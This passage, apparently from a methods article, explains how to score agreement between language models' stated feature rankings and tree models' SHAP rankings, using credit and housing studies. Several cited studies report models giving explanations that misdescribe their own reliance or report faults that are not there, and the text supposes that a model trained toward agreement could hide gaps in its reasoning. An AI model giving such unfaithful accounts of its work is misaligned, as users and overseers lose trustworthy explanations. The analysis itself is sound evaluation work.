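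The names-only list is the same for every row. A stated ranking can beat it by reflecting what is unusual about a house, such as a waterfront view. An average over all rows may hide this, so it helps to score separately the rows where the tree model's top five features differ most from its usual top five.

The best score a researcher can expect is also below 1, since tree models trained on the same data produce different SHAP rankings. Balfaqih and Arief measured this variation by training each model 20 times on different random splits of the freight data and comparing all 190 pairs of rankings. For their two tree ensembles, the average Jaccard similarity of the top five features was 0.76 and 0.80, or a little over four shared features. Spearman's coefficient over all 47 features averaged 0.76 to 0.79, because the order of the many unimportant features was mostly noise. It would therefore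 make little sense to fault a language model for scoring below 0.9 on these data.

The ceiling varies too much between datasets to borrow from another study. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), the SHAP rankings of random forests trained with different seeds on elite football data had an average Spearman coefficient of 0.990. *TabSHAP* (2026) reports a coefficient of about 0.65 between the reliance ranking of a fine-tuned language model and XGBoost's SHAP ranking on census income data, and takes this as a sign that the two models work differently. That coefficient would be fairly close to the ceiling if retrained XGBoost models agreed with each other at 0.77 on those data, but far below it if they agreed at 0.99.

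Near-duplicate features limit how closely a language model's ranking can be expected to agree with a SHAP ranking, because their order can change from one trained model to the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) looked at 50 XGBoost models trained on breast cancer data. Two measurements of tumour cells, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. Three other highly correlated pairs flipped in 28% to 42% of comparisons. A language model that ranks perimeter above area has about an even chance of matching the order in any one of these models, so the researcher should merge such features or leave the pair out when calculating Kendall's coefficient.

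A stated ranking can score above the ceiling. Each retrained model's ranking contains some noise, so a ranking close to their average can match each of them better than they match each other. The researcher should score the stated ranking against every retrained tree model and average the results, so that the score doesn't depend on a single seed.

### A worked example with credit data

AlMarri and colleagues published the SHAP importances of ten LendingClub loan features for LightGBM and Gemma-2-9B, which show how much the choice of measure and grouping can matter. Both rankings come from SHAP, so the comparison is between the features each model relies on and doesn't cover any ranking stated in Gemma's explanations.

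In the table below, tied features share the average of their positions. The last two columns give the ranks after merging grade with sub-grade.

| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma | LightGBM rank | Gemma rank | LightGBM, merged | Gemma, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Term | 0.023 | 0.002 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
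| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.019 | 0.019 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Open accounts | 0.018 | 0.004 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Revolving utilization | 0.018 | 0.044 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Loan amount | 0.018 | 0.006 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Home ownership | 0.015 | 0.012 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 10 | 1 | with sub-grade | with sub-grade |

The top-five lists share three features: sub-grade, annual income, and either interest rate or the debt-to-income ratio, which tie for fifth place in Gemma's ranking. These are in the same order in both lists, so Kendall's coefficient for them alone is 1. Over all ten features, Kendall's coefficient is 0.02 and Spearman's is exactly 0. Rank-biased overlap for the top five, with *p* = 0.8, is 0.42, compared with 0.34 for random lists from ten features.

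AlMarri and colleagues report a strong overlap in the top features when discussing this table, but write in their abstract that the rankings diverge notably. If both lists are drawn from these ten features, three matches out of five is weak evidence of overlap, because half of all random pairs of lists would share at least three.

Grade and term account for 80% of the squared rank differences. If grade and sub-grade are merged by adding their importances, the merged feature scores 0.075 for LightGBM and 0.125 for Gemma and ranks first in both. Spearman's coefficient then rises from 0 to 0.38, and the top-five overlap from three to four.

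However, adding the means gives only an upper limit on the merged feature's importance. The lower limit is the difference between the means, 0.049 for LightGBM and 0.033 for Gemma. The merged feature stays first for LightGBM across this range. For Gemma, it would fall to second, behind revolving utilization, if its importance were below 0.044, which would make Spearman's coefficient 0.28. Grade and sub-grade measure nearly the same thing, so they probably push most predictions the same way, and 0.38 is the more likely figure. Either value could easily arise by chance, because the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.35 for random rankings of nine features.

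The table also lists only ten of the 21 features in the data. AlMarri and colleagues mention that Gemma spreads its importance over features such as loan purpose and the borrower's verification status, which are not in the table. If either belongs in Gemma's overall top five, the true overlap could be lower than three. In their second study, AlMarri and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the two models' SHAP rankings over all the features in the loan data, and they report a Kendall's coefficient of 0.000.

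### Measuring direction separately

In the credit table, interest rate has similar importance for LightGBM (0.022) and Gemma (0.019) and ranks near the middle for both, but the direction of its effect differs. A higher interest rate raises the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM and lowers it in all three language models. LightGBM's result seems odd, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. One possible reason is that sub-grade already accounts for most of the risk, so the remaining effect of interest rate could be positive or negative.

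Measures based only on the size of SHAP values can't detect a change of sign. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example of two explanations whose scores have identical sizes but different signs. Spearman's coefficient, computed on the sizes, is 1.00, while the ordinary correlation between the signed scores is −0.83. The difference matters a great deal to a rejected loan applicant, because the sign shows whether a high interest rate counted for or against the loan.

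Sign agreement is easy to apply to a single row, because each SHAP value has a sign. Mean absolute SHAP discards the sign, so a comparison for the whole dataset needs another way to define direction. In their second study, AlMarri and colleagues checked the language models' statements by correlating each feature's SHAP values with the feature's own values. They called the effect positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. This works for numbers such as income, but not for unordered categories such as loan purpose or for a merged location feature, which has no single direction. A feature that raises predictions at both extremes might also be labeled neutral.

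Direction also needs a chance baseline. Gemma's SHAP values had the same sign as LightGBM's for 50% of the loan features, which is what coin flips would produce. AlMarri and colleagues recommend measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>*o*</sub> is the observed share of matches, and *p*<sub>*e*</sub> is the share expected if each side kept its overall mix of answers but assigned them to features at random. Suppose two models each give 10 of 12 features a positive effect and two a negative one, but have no negative features in common. They match on eight features, or 67%, but the expected share is 72%, so kappa is −0.2.

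A stated ranking usually doesn't include the direction of each feature's effect, so the researcher has to ask for it. It is better to ask "did this feature raise or lower the predicted price?" than whether the effect was positive, because in a credit model "positive" could mean good for the borrower or more likely to default.

### What to report

For most comparisons, top-K overlap is the best main score because readers can understand it immediately and work out the chance level. If the rankings cover all features, researchers can also report Kendall's coefficient. Rank-biased overlap is useful to add if the order near the top matters. Researchers should choose the measure, *K* and any value of *p* before seeing the results, since the same pair of rankings can support very different conclusions depending on these choices.

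The researcher should report the score with *K*, the number of features after merging, the list of groups, the chance level, the names-only baseline, the ceiling from retrained tree models and an interval. The researcher can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling the rows, picking one of the retrained tree models and one of the language model's repeated answers each time, and recomputing the score. Rows from the same building, or repeated listings of the same home, should be resampled as whole clusters.

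If the comparison involves a reliance ranking, the interval should also include the error from estimating SHAP values by sampling. This error can be large for single rows. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tested sampled explanations of neural networks on five datasets and could not confirm which feature ranked first, at the 5% significance level, for more than a quarter of the inputs.

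With invented numbers, a complete result might read: "Across 1,000 houses and 13 feature groups, the stated and tree rankings shared 3.4 of their top five features on average (95% interval 3.1 to 3.7). Random lists would share 1.9, a ranking from feature names alone shared 3.2, and retrained tree models shared 4.4 with each other." The language model's ranking agreed with the tree ranking much more than chance would predict, but the interval includes the names-only score, so the model's ranking may not depend at all on the houses it had just valued.

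## When the language model explains the tree model's predictions

A bank may score loans with XGBoost and use a language model only to explain the scores. The XGBoost model's SHAP ranking is an imperfect but reasonable record of what the explanation should contain, so agreement with it is evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between a language model that explains a separate model and one that explains itself. When a language model explains itself, its explanation can fail to match its predictions. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), for example, a language model made predictions for 20 small datasets and described the rule it had used. In 4 of the 10 tasks where its predictions fitted the data, the rule it described did not fit them.

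The test is also stricter because there is only one model to describe. When GPT-4o-mini listed the features behind its own house price predictions, LightGBM was just one of many tree models that could have served for comparison. An explanation of the bank's XGBoost model has to match that particular model. If the bank's model relies on income, an explanation that names employment length instead is wrong, even if a retrained copy would have relied on employment length. The ceiling from retrained tree models therefore doesn't apply, and the best possible score is 1, apart from any doubt about how to compute the SHAP values.

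### Copying a ranking

Geng and colleagues tested language models as explainers, first with the correct ranking in the prompt and then without it. They used 39,239 LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2011, with 24 features and about six repaid loans for every default, and trained an XGBoost model and a logistic regression. They selected 500 test loans: 125 correctly predicted defaults, 125 correctly predicted repayments and 125 of each kind of error. The language models were GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is current.

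In the first task, the prompt listed the features in order of importance and instructed the language model to "reproduce the feature order exactly as provided" rather than reorder them using its knowledge of credit risk. Apart from the one altered feature name, all 3,000 answers were perfect.

This result shows that the models can transcribe a list. The printed prompt contains only the names in order, with no borrower data or SHAP values. A few lines of code could do the same job. A language model that copied a shuffled ranking would also get a perfect score, although the ranking would be false. Geng and colleagues accept that the result doesn't show understanding of XGBoost. They suggest a harder test that gives the language model both the borrower's data and a shuffled ranking, to see whether it follows the ranking or overrides it.

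Banks also want written explanations, and turning a ranking into prose leaves more room for error. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from four gradient-boosted models and a neural network. They scored its features by averaging SHAP with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a black box's predictions near one row. They then gave the top four features, with the direction of each effect, to Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and asked it to explain the prediction in two or three sentences. In the case they audited, Phi-2 described three of the four features as raising the risk, although the scores indicated that they lowered it.

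Pratama and Tseng connect this error to unstable attributions, because income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. But this split would be expected if low incomes raise risk and high incomes lower it, and the prompt stated the direction for this applicant. Phi-2 seems more likely to have failed to use the signs it was given. A single case can't show how often this happens, and larger models may do much better. Either way, their recommendation to check the finished text against the attributions instead of relying on a careful prompt is sound.

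### Guessing a ranking

In the second task, Geng and colleagues gave the language models the borrower's 24 values and the predicted probability of default, but no ranking. They asked the models either to name the four features that had contributed most or to rank all 24. The short version imitates the brief list of reasons a lender might give a rejected applicant. They also ran both versions with two worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the average overlap with the correct list. The top-five figures come from the full rankings, which Gemini failed to complete.

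| | GPT-4-turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, top four, no examples | 0.214 | 0.233 | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| XGBoost, top four, two examples | 0.383 | 0.321 | 0.204 | 0.167 |
| XGBoost, top five, no examples | 0.228 | 0.242 | – | 0.208 |
| XGBoost, top five, two examples | 0.423 | 0.315 | – | 0.208 |
| Logistic regression, top four, no examples | 0.199 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.167 |
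| Logistic regression, top four, two examples | 0.515 | 0.415 | 0.182 | 0.167 |
| Logistic regression, top five, no examples | 0.392 | 0.210 | – | 0.208 |
| Logistic regression, top five, two examples | 0.609 | 0.536 | – | 0.208 |

When explaining XGBoost's predictions without examples, GPT-4-turbo and Claude scored barely above chance, and Gemini scored below it. GPT-4-turbo's short list contained none of XGBoost's top four features for 151 of the 500 loans, compared with about 228 expected from random lists. It never contained all four.

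The language models could hardly have done much better, because the prompt did not show which features determined the prediction. Suppose one model calculates risk from income alone and another from credit score alone, and both give a certain borrower a 15% chance of default. The borrower's data and the prediction are the same, but the correct explanations are completely different. For any given loan, the prompts for XGBoost and logistic regression differed only in the name of the model and the predicted probability.

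A language model in this position has to rely on what it knows about lending. That can produce scores below chance, such as Claude's 0.064 for logistic regression, if the model being explained doesn't weight features as common sense would suggest. Geng and colleagues give one sample ranking, apparently from the logistic regression, in which the debt-to-income ratio comes 11th, credit utilization 16th and the interest rate 17th, though a credit analyst might well have named all three as important.

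Geng and colleagues suggest that general knowledge of credit risk matches XGBoost better than logistic regression because XGBoost predicts more accurately. The top-four results for Claude and Gemini fit this idea, but GPT-4-turbo's top-five results contradict it, with an overlap of 0.392 for logistic regression and 0.228 for XGBoost.

### What two examples can teach

The worked examples were the training loans with the highest and lowest predicted risk, each with its correct list of features. These examples raised GPT-4-turbo's top-five overlap from 0.228 to 0.423 for XGBoost and from 0.392 to 0.609 for logistic regression. Geng and colleagues attribute the larger gains for logistic regression to its simpler structure. Logistic regression multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the same features tend to matter for many borrowers, whereas in XGBoost a feature can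 matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for another.

But the language models could also have improved their scores by reusing feature names from the examples, without learning how any feature affects the risk. In the top-four version, the two logistic regression examples name seven different features, which include the first six in the printed sample ranking.

To help separate the two explanations, a researcher could use a control that submits the same list for every loan, made up of the features with the highest average importance in the training data. If the language model doesn't score higher than this list, it may have learned only which features usually matter. The study has no such control, so the rise to 0.423 doesn't show that GPT-4-turbo could explain individual XGBoost predictions.

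### Inferring importance from the model's outputs

An earlier and more favourable study, *In-Context Explainers* (2023), gave the language model much more information. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues made copies of a row with small random changes to its values, then ran the model being explained on those copies. They put 16 of the results in a prompt and asked GPT-4 which features mattered most. They named the features A, B, C and so on, which stopped GPT-4 from relying on general knowledge. The models being explained were logistic regressions and neural networks, not trees.

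For logistic regression, GPT-4 had to find the features with the largest weights from the 16 altered rows alone. Its answers were scored by their overlap with the top one to three features. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4 scored 0.646 on credit card data, compared with 0.173 for random lists, and 0.756 on data about reoffending, compared with 0.308.

SHAP's low score of 0.212 on the same credit card data doesn't mean that GPT-4 explained the model better. Kroeger and colleagues compared every method only with the model's weights. SHAP values in a linear model also depend on how far each feature is from its average, so they can differ from the weights even when they are correct. LIME, which estimates the weights, scored 0.988.

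When LIME had only 16 altered rows, it performed about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4 seems to have extracted roughly what a small regression would, but not reliably. With a shorter prompt that only told it to think about the question, it found the most important feature for every credit card row but for only 1% of the reoffending rows, where random guesses were right 13% of the time. GPT-4 took about 26 minutes to explain 100 rows, while SHAP took about 10 seconds.

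Kroeger and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a few solved examples, each with an explanation from an established method. They found that four examples were enough for GPT-4 to imitate the method closely. For logistic regression, however, several of these methods rank features by the size of their weights, so the ranking is the same for every row and the examples already contain the correct answer. This part of the study is therefore closer to Geng and colleagues' copying task.

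Menevse, Raza and colleagues (2027) were more sceptical in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Local Explanations for Linear Additive Models*, presented in July 2026. They also used linear models, but checked the explanations against each feature's contribution to the individual prediction. In a linear model, these contributions follow directly from the weights and the row's values, so the test doesn't depend on SHAP or LIME being right. The language models did not consistently recover the contributions. With few examples in the prompt, they did about as well as LIME, but with more examples their performance levelled off or declined.

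The plateau is strange for a method that learns from the examples. With ten features, a regression needs at least 11 rows to determine the weights and the constant, so adding rows should help up to that number. This suggests that the language models were roughly estimating the pattern instead of calculating it. Tree models would probably be even harder, because a feature's effect can change abruptly at a split or depend on the other features.

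### Letting the language model query the tree model

To explain a tree model's predictions faithfully, a language model needs either the tree model's attributions or enough of its outputs and a reliable way to calculate the attributions from them. Software can provide the outputs and do the calculation if the language model can choose its own test rows and run the tree model on them.

Kim and colleagues compared language models with and without this access on three gradient-boosted classifiers, which predicted diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. They scored each explanation by whether it helped an evaluator predict if a change to the row would raise or lower the classifier's predicted probability. Without any tools, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.74, compared with 0.5 for chance. That score could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had information about the classifiers.

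The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature (glucose, loan amount or number of prior crimes). Qwen3-8B's general knowledge still suggested that the missing feature mattered, and the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, but 0.68 according to its text. A version that tested its claims by editing rows and running the classifier on them scored 0.70 before the feature was removed and 0.71 after.

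The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 12 questions per dataset, and without tools the score for diabetes rose after the retraining, from 0.71 to 0.79. But the method is useful for checking whether a language model is reciting common sense, because it changes the tree model without changing the language model's prior knowledge.

The strongest result comes from GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave it a tool for running calculations and getting a model's predictions for any patients it made up. The 32 models, eight of them gradient-boosted trees, used 25 features to predict death or disability after a stroke. For each one, GPT-6 Astra had to write a formula that approximated the model and list the model's faults. This took a median of 12 tool calls and 16 minutes.

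GPT-6 Astra's formulas for the tree models reproduced 97.7% of the variation in the log-odds for later patients, compared with 94.8% for a simpler formula that the researchers fitted themselves. For two neural networks, also giving it the weights raised the figure only from 94.7% to 95.1%. Liu and Yang did not ask for a feature ranking, but a language model with this access could calculate SHAP values itself instead of guessing the order.

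The formulas were accurate but long, with a median of 128 terms, so a loan officer or doctor would still need a shorter explanation. Shortening the formulas creates another opportunity for error, as turning attributions into prose did with Phi-2.

Liu and Yang had also planted a fault in 24 of the models, such as making an established risk factor lower the predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra found the fault in 69 of 72 runs, but the prompt had named the three kinds of fault to look for, and a script written to detect these faults found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that could be checked failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, usually a minor step in a tree-based model's predictions. However, 15% of all checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in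 the model.

Even when the language model has full query access to the tree model, someone should check its explanation before a customer or doctor reads it. A program can do much of this checking. If the explanation says that a higher income lowered the risk, the program can enter a lower income, rerun the tree model and check whether the predicted risk rises.

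## Why agreement does not show that a model describes itself correctly

When a language model explains its own predictions instead of a tree model's, getting from agreement to faithfulness requires an extra assumption. The full argument is:

1. The stated ranking matches the tree ranking.
2. The language model relies on the same features as the tree model, so its reliance ranking also matches the tree ranking.
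3. Therefore, the stated ranking matches the reliance ranking, which makes it faithful.

Comparing the stated ranking with the tree ranking tests only the first premise. More rows or a better similarity measure would make that test more precise, but would provide no evidence of the shared reliance assumed in step 2. To check that assumption, a researcher has to measure the language model's reliance ranking. The researcher can then judge faithfulness by comparing that ranking directly with the stated one, without the tree model.

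### Whether the two models rely on the same features

Evidence for shared reliance varies between studies. The Spearman coefficient of 0.65 in *TabSHAP* suggests a fair amount of shared reliance between a fine-tuned language model and XGBoost. In their second study, AlMarri and colleagues found almost none when they compared the SHAP rankings of four open language models with LightGBM's on three financial tasks. Kendall's coefficient averaged 0.15 for loan repayment, 0.04 for company bankruptcy and −0.19 for whether finance workers would lose their licences. The twelve values ranged from −0.35 to 0.28. Random rankings of this many features have a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.19, so every value is within two standard deviations of zero.

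The language models in that study were also poor predictors, which may explain part of the difference. They made predictions zero-shot, while the TabSHAP model had been trained on labelled rows. Sampling error in the SHAP estimates would also push the coefficients towards zero.

Two accurate models can rely on different features, because many different models can predict equally well, as the Rashomon set shows. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model uses its inputs at all. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, re-evaluated Tabula-8B, a language model fine-tuned on about four million tables. On one stroke dataset it was right 94.9% of the time but had a Cohen's kappa of zero, as would a program that always answers "no stroke". On 65 of the 165 datasets, it did no better than always giving the most common answer.

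A language model that gives the same answer for every patient relies on none of the patient's features. It could still list age and blood pressure as the most important features, and a tree model trained to detect strokes might well rank the same features highly. The two lists would agree even though the language model used neither feature.

### What two correlations imply about a third

Even when the model's reliance on features partly matches the tree's, agreement between the stated and tree rankings does not show that the model describes itself correctly. Suppose the stated and tree rankings have a Spearman coefficient of 0.8, and the reliance and tree rankings have one of 0.65. The coefficient between the stated and reliance rankings, which measures faithfulness, can then be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.98.

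If *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the two known correlations, the limits are

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

Here *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> is 0.52 and the square root is 0.456.

The limits follow from treating each ranking as an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature, so that the correlation between two rankings is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, and 0.65 to 49 degrees. The angle between the stated and reliance arrows can therefore range from 13 degrees, if they lie on the same side of the tree arrow, to 86 degrees, if they lie on opposite sides. These angles give correlations of 0.98 and 0.06.

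Rankings of only six features can get close to both limits. In this invented example, language models A and B give the same stated ranking but rely on different features:

| Feature | Tree | Stated by A and B | Reliance of A | Reliance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Location | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Grade | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Bathrooms | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Age | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
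| Condition | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The stated ranking has a correlation of 0.77 with the tree ranking, and each model's reliance ranking has a correlation of 0.66 with it. But the correlation between the stated and reliance rankings is 0.09 for A and 0.89 for B. A puts grade at the top of its list and relies on it least. A researcher can't distinguish A from B by comparison with the tree model, even knowing that both reliance rankings correlate with the tree ranking at 0.66.

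The exact value between the limits depends on a third quantity, the partial correlation *p*:

$$r_{\text{faithfulness}} = r_1 r_2 + p\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

The quantity *p* measures whether the stated and reliance rankings differ from the tree ranking in the same way. If a language model relies on grade more than the tree model does and also ranks it higher, this raises *p*. An accurate self-description would therefore tend to produce a positive *p*, but comparing the stated ranking with the tree ranking gives no information about *p*. If the differences are unrelated, *p* is zero and the correlation is 0.52.

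The limits for other pairs of correlations show how much shared reliance the argument needs:

| Stated and tree | Reliance and tree | Lowest faithfulness | Highest faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

If the stated ranking is identical to the tree ranking, its correlation with the reliance ranking is exactly 0.65, the same as the tree ranking's. Moving a stated ranking closer to the tree ranking can therefore make it less faithful. The lower limit is above zero only if the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1, and in the first row they add up to 1.06.

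Top-K overlap has similar limits. If the tree model's list shares *a* of its *K* features with the stated list and *b* with the reliance list, then the stated and reliance lists share at least *a* + *b* − *K* features. In the published loan table, Gemma-2-9B's reliance list shared three of its five features with LightGBM's. If Gemma's stated list also shared three with LightGBM's, Gemma's two lists could share anywhere from one to five features.

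### Agreement from general knowledge

Two rankings can agree because both reflect the same facts about the world. A tree model learns from sales data that larger houses cost more, and a language model learns it from text. The language model can then name floor area as an important feature without any information about how it reached its own prediction.

Jeong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because their five language models scored features from the names alone and had made no predictions to explain. The larger models' scores still generally agreed better with XGBoost's SHAP rankings. So if a newer, larger model's explanations agree better with LightGBM, that isn't evidence that the model describes itself better, because its general knowledge may have improved.

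The language models might have seen some of the study's 14 datasets, or published analyses of them, during training. To address this, Jeong and colleagues included four datasets published in 2023, after the training cutoffs of all five models. They trained simple linear models on growing numbers of features, chosen by GPT-4's scores, by ten statistical methods that had access to the data, or at random. The table summarises how well the chosen features predicted the outcome:

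| Outcome to predict | Better if | GPT-4 | Best statistical method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an Australian car costs over $30,000 | Higher | 0.887 | 0.920 | 0.786 |
| Whether a YouTube channel has over 20 million subscribers | Higher | 0.847 | 0.826 | 0.695 |
| A basketball player's points per game | Lower | 0.158 | 0.057 | 1.180 |
| A New York rideshare driver's pay for a trip | Lower | 1.98 | 1.54 | 3.16 |

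The features GPT-4 chose were far better than random on all four new datasets, and on the YouTube data they beat every statistical method. GPT-4 also did well on hospital records that are not publicly available and have about 3,000 features. Memorised tables can't explain these results, although general facts about cars or basketball can. The correlation with SHAP is an average over all 14 datasets, so the results on the new ones mainly show that GPT-4 chose useful features, not that its ranking matched XGBoost's.

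Li, Tan and Liu (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*, asked four language models to score features using two kinds of prompt, to compare general knowledge with evidence from data. One prompt described the dataset and the feature in words, and the other gave between 16 and 128 pairs of values for the feature and the outcome. The descriptions led to better features in nearly every comparison, and larger models benefited from them more clearly. With the pairs of values, performance on classification tasks fell when the number of examples rose from 64 to 128. The models were evidently better at recalling which features usually matter than at working this out from numbers, though newer models may be much better at the latter.

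A more recent experiment separated feature names from the columns they describe. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 a list of features with summary statistics, such as each column's mean and range, but hid the names of the dataset and the outcome. The features kept their real names, got anonymous ones, or had their names swapped so that every name was attached to the wrong column. They kept the number of selected features the same in all three conditions so that the names could not affect the results by making the model select more or fewer features.

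On housing data from Ames, Iowa, the features Qwen selected when shown the real names explained 89% of the variation in the outcome. Those it selected when the names were swapped explained 54%. The two selections shared roughly half of their names but no columns of data. Qwen had selected by name, even though the summary statistics next to the names belonged to other features.

Across the three datasets with numerical outcomes, the average share of variation explained rose from 36% with anonymous column names to 56% with real ones. Real names made little difference across the three classification datasets. Qwen had no information about how any column related to the outcome, so it had little to use except the names. The Ames result shows that a model can produce a list from names alone, but not how often this happens when a model explains a prediction it has just made.

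A list based on the feature names isn't necessarily unfaithful, because the predictions may depend on the names too. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 income data from a 2022 survey along with 20 solved examples. Its accuracy was about 78% with the real names and values, but 57% when they replaced the names with X1, X2 and so on and rescaled the numbers. If the model relies on general knowledge for both its predictions and its explanation, a generic list could be accurate by coincidence.

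But the same knowledge can affect an explanation and a prediction differently. AlMarri and colleagues found that their models' statements about whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction often contradicted the models' own SHAP values. They suspect this happened because of associations with words in the feature names.

### Agreement from memorised data

Researchers often use public datasets, and a language model may have memorised some of them. Bordt and colleagues developed four tests for this. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

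- the first rows of a file, and asked for the next ones
- several consecutive rows from a random place in the file, and asked for the next row
- the same kind of rows, and asked for only the first token of the next row
- one row with a highly distinctive value missing, such as a name, and asked for that value

Both models could reproduce the opening rows of all six popular datasets in the study, including the Titanic passenger list and the Adult income data. For four of the six, at least one model could also reproduce material from elsewhere in the file. Neither model showed any sign of having memorised the five newer or less accessible datasets.

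A model that has memorised a dataset can name features that its predictions don't depend on. GPT-4 predicted who survived in the original Titanic data with 96% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Its accuracy fell to 82% when Bordt and colleagues altered irrelevant digits and disguised names and other identifiers. GPT-4 had probably recognised many of the passengers. If asked to explain its predictions, it might have listed sex, ticket class and age, which a tree model would probably also rank highly. But its predictions for the passengers it recognised would have depended on whatever identified them.

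A language model could also have memorised the tree ranking. Bordt and colleagues note that the opening rows of popular datasets often appear in published code notebooks. Notebooks about the Titanic data often include a chart of feature importance. A language model trained on these notebooks could reproduce a typical tree ranking without drawing on any of its own predictions.

A model can learn a dataset's statistics without memorising its rows. Given only the name and features of a California housing dataset, GPT-3.5 generated new rows with realistic coordinates and roughly the right correlations between features. Learning such statistics would help it guess which features a tree model uses.

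Tests that look for exact copies can therefore miss relevant knowledge. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) instead used multiple-choice questions that asked models to pick the real row out of five similar ones or the right values for hidden cells. It found evidence of prior exposure for four of eight public datasets, including some where the tests by Bordt and colleagues had found none in the same models. However, it counted any result significantly better than random guessing as evidence. A model could pass by knowing which combinations of values are plausible, so the evidence is stronger where the model also beat the paper's baselines built from the data's statistics.

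Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. Gorla and Puduppully point out that the same records can appear in several tables under different column names, which makes the duplicates hard to detect.

The safest data for a comparison are private or were published after the language model's training cutoff. The 2023 datasets that Jeong and colleagues used no longer qualify, because they predate the cutoffs of current models. New data rule out memorisation, but a model can still use its general knowledge of houses or loans.

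### A faithful explanation that disagrees with the tree

Disagreement with the tree model doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful either. Suppose a language model values houses from their floor area, grade, bathrooms and age, and completely ignores location. Giving a house a new address never changes its predicted price. Asked to rank the features, the model can give an honest answer or repeat common wisdom:

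| Feature | Tree | Reliance | Honest answer | Common wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Floor area | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Grade | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bathrooms | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Age | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The honest answer matches the reliance ranking perfectly but has a Spearman coefficient of 0 with the tree ranking. The common-wisdom answer has the reverse results, so it would score higher than the honest answer if they were judged by agreement with the tree ranking.

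The honest answer is also more useful to a buyer, because it shows that the valuation ignores location. GPT-4o-mini omitted location in the house-price study, possibly because its valuations also ignored it. A language model trained to agree with tree rankings could learn to give explanations that no longer reveal such gaps, while its predictions stayed the same.

### What the comparison can still contribute

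Agreement is good evidence of domain knowledge. Jeong and colleagues suggest using language models to decide which data to collect, for example which medical tests to run before a study begins. That decision depends on which features predict the outcome, not on how the language model would make its own predictions, so a ranking from a model trained on real outcomes is a suitable benchmark.

Researchers have to check this knowledge separately in each field. When Li and colleagues applied their method to survival data for lung cancer patients, the language model had trouble with gene names, so they added descriptions from a public database. The features it then chose gave a concordance score of 0.657, compared with 0.652 for randomly chosen features. This score measures how well predictions rank patients by survival time.

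A comparison with a tree model can also catch absurd explanations. If a language model's explanation ranks a house's listing number as the most important feature, but the tree model gives that number almost no weight, something is probably wrong. The explanation may be false, or the language model may be relying on an irrelevant number. Either problem deserves investigation, but the comparison can't show which it is.

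Agreement can also be weak evidence of faithfulness. How weak depends on how much more often faithful explanations agree with the tree model than unfaithful ones do. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an explanation is faithful after the researcher observes agreement:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

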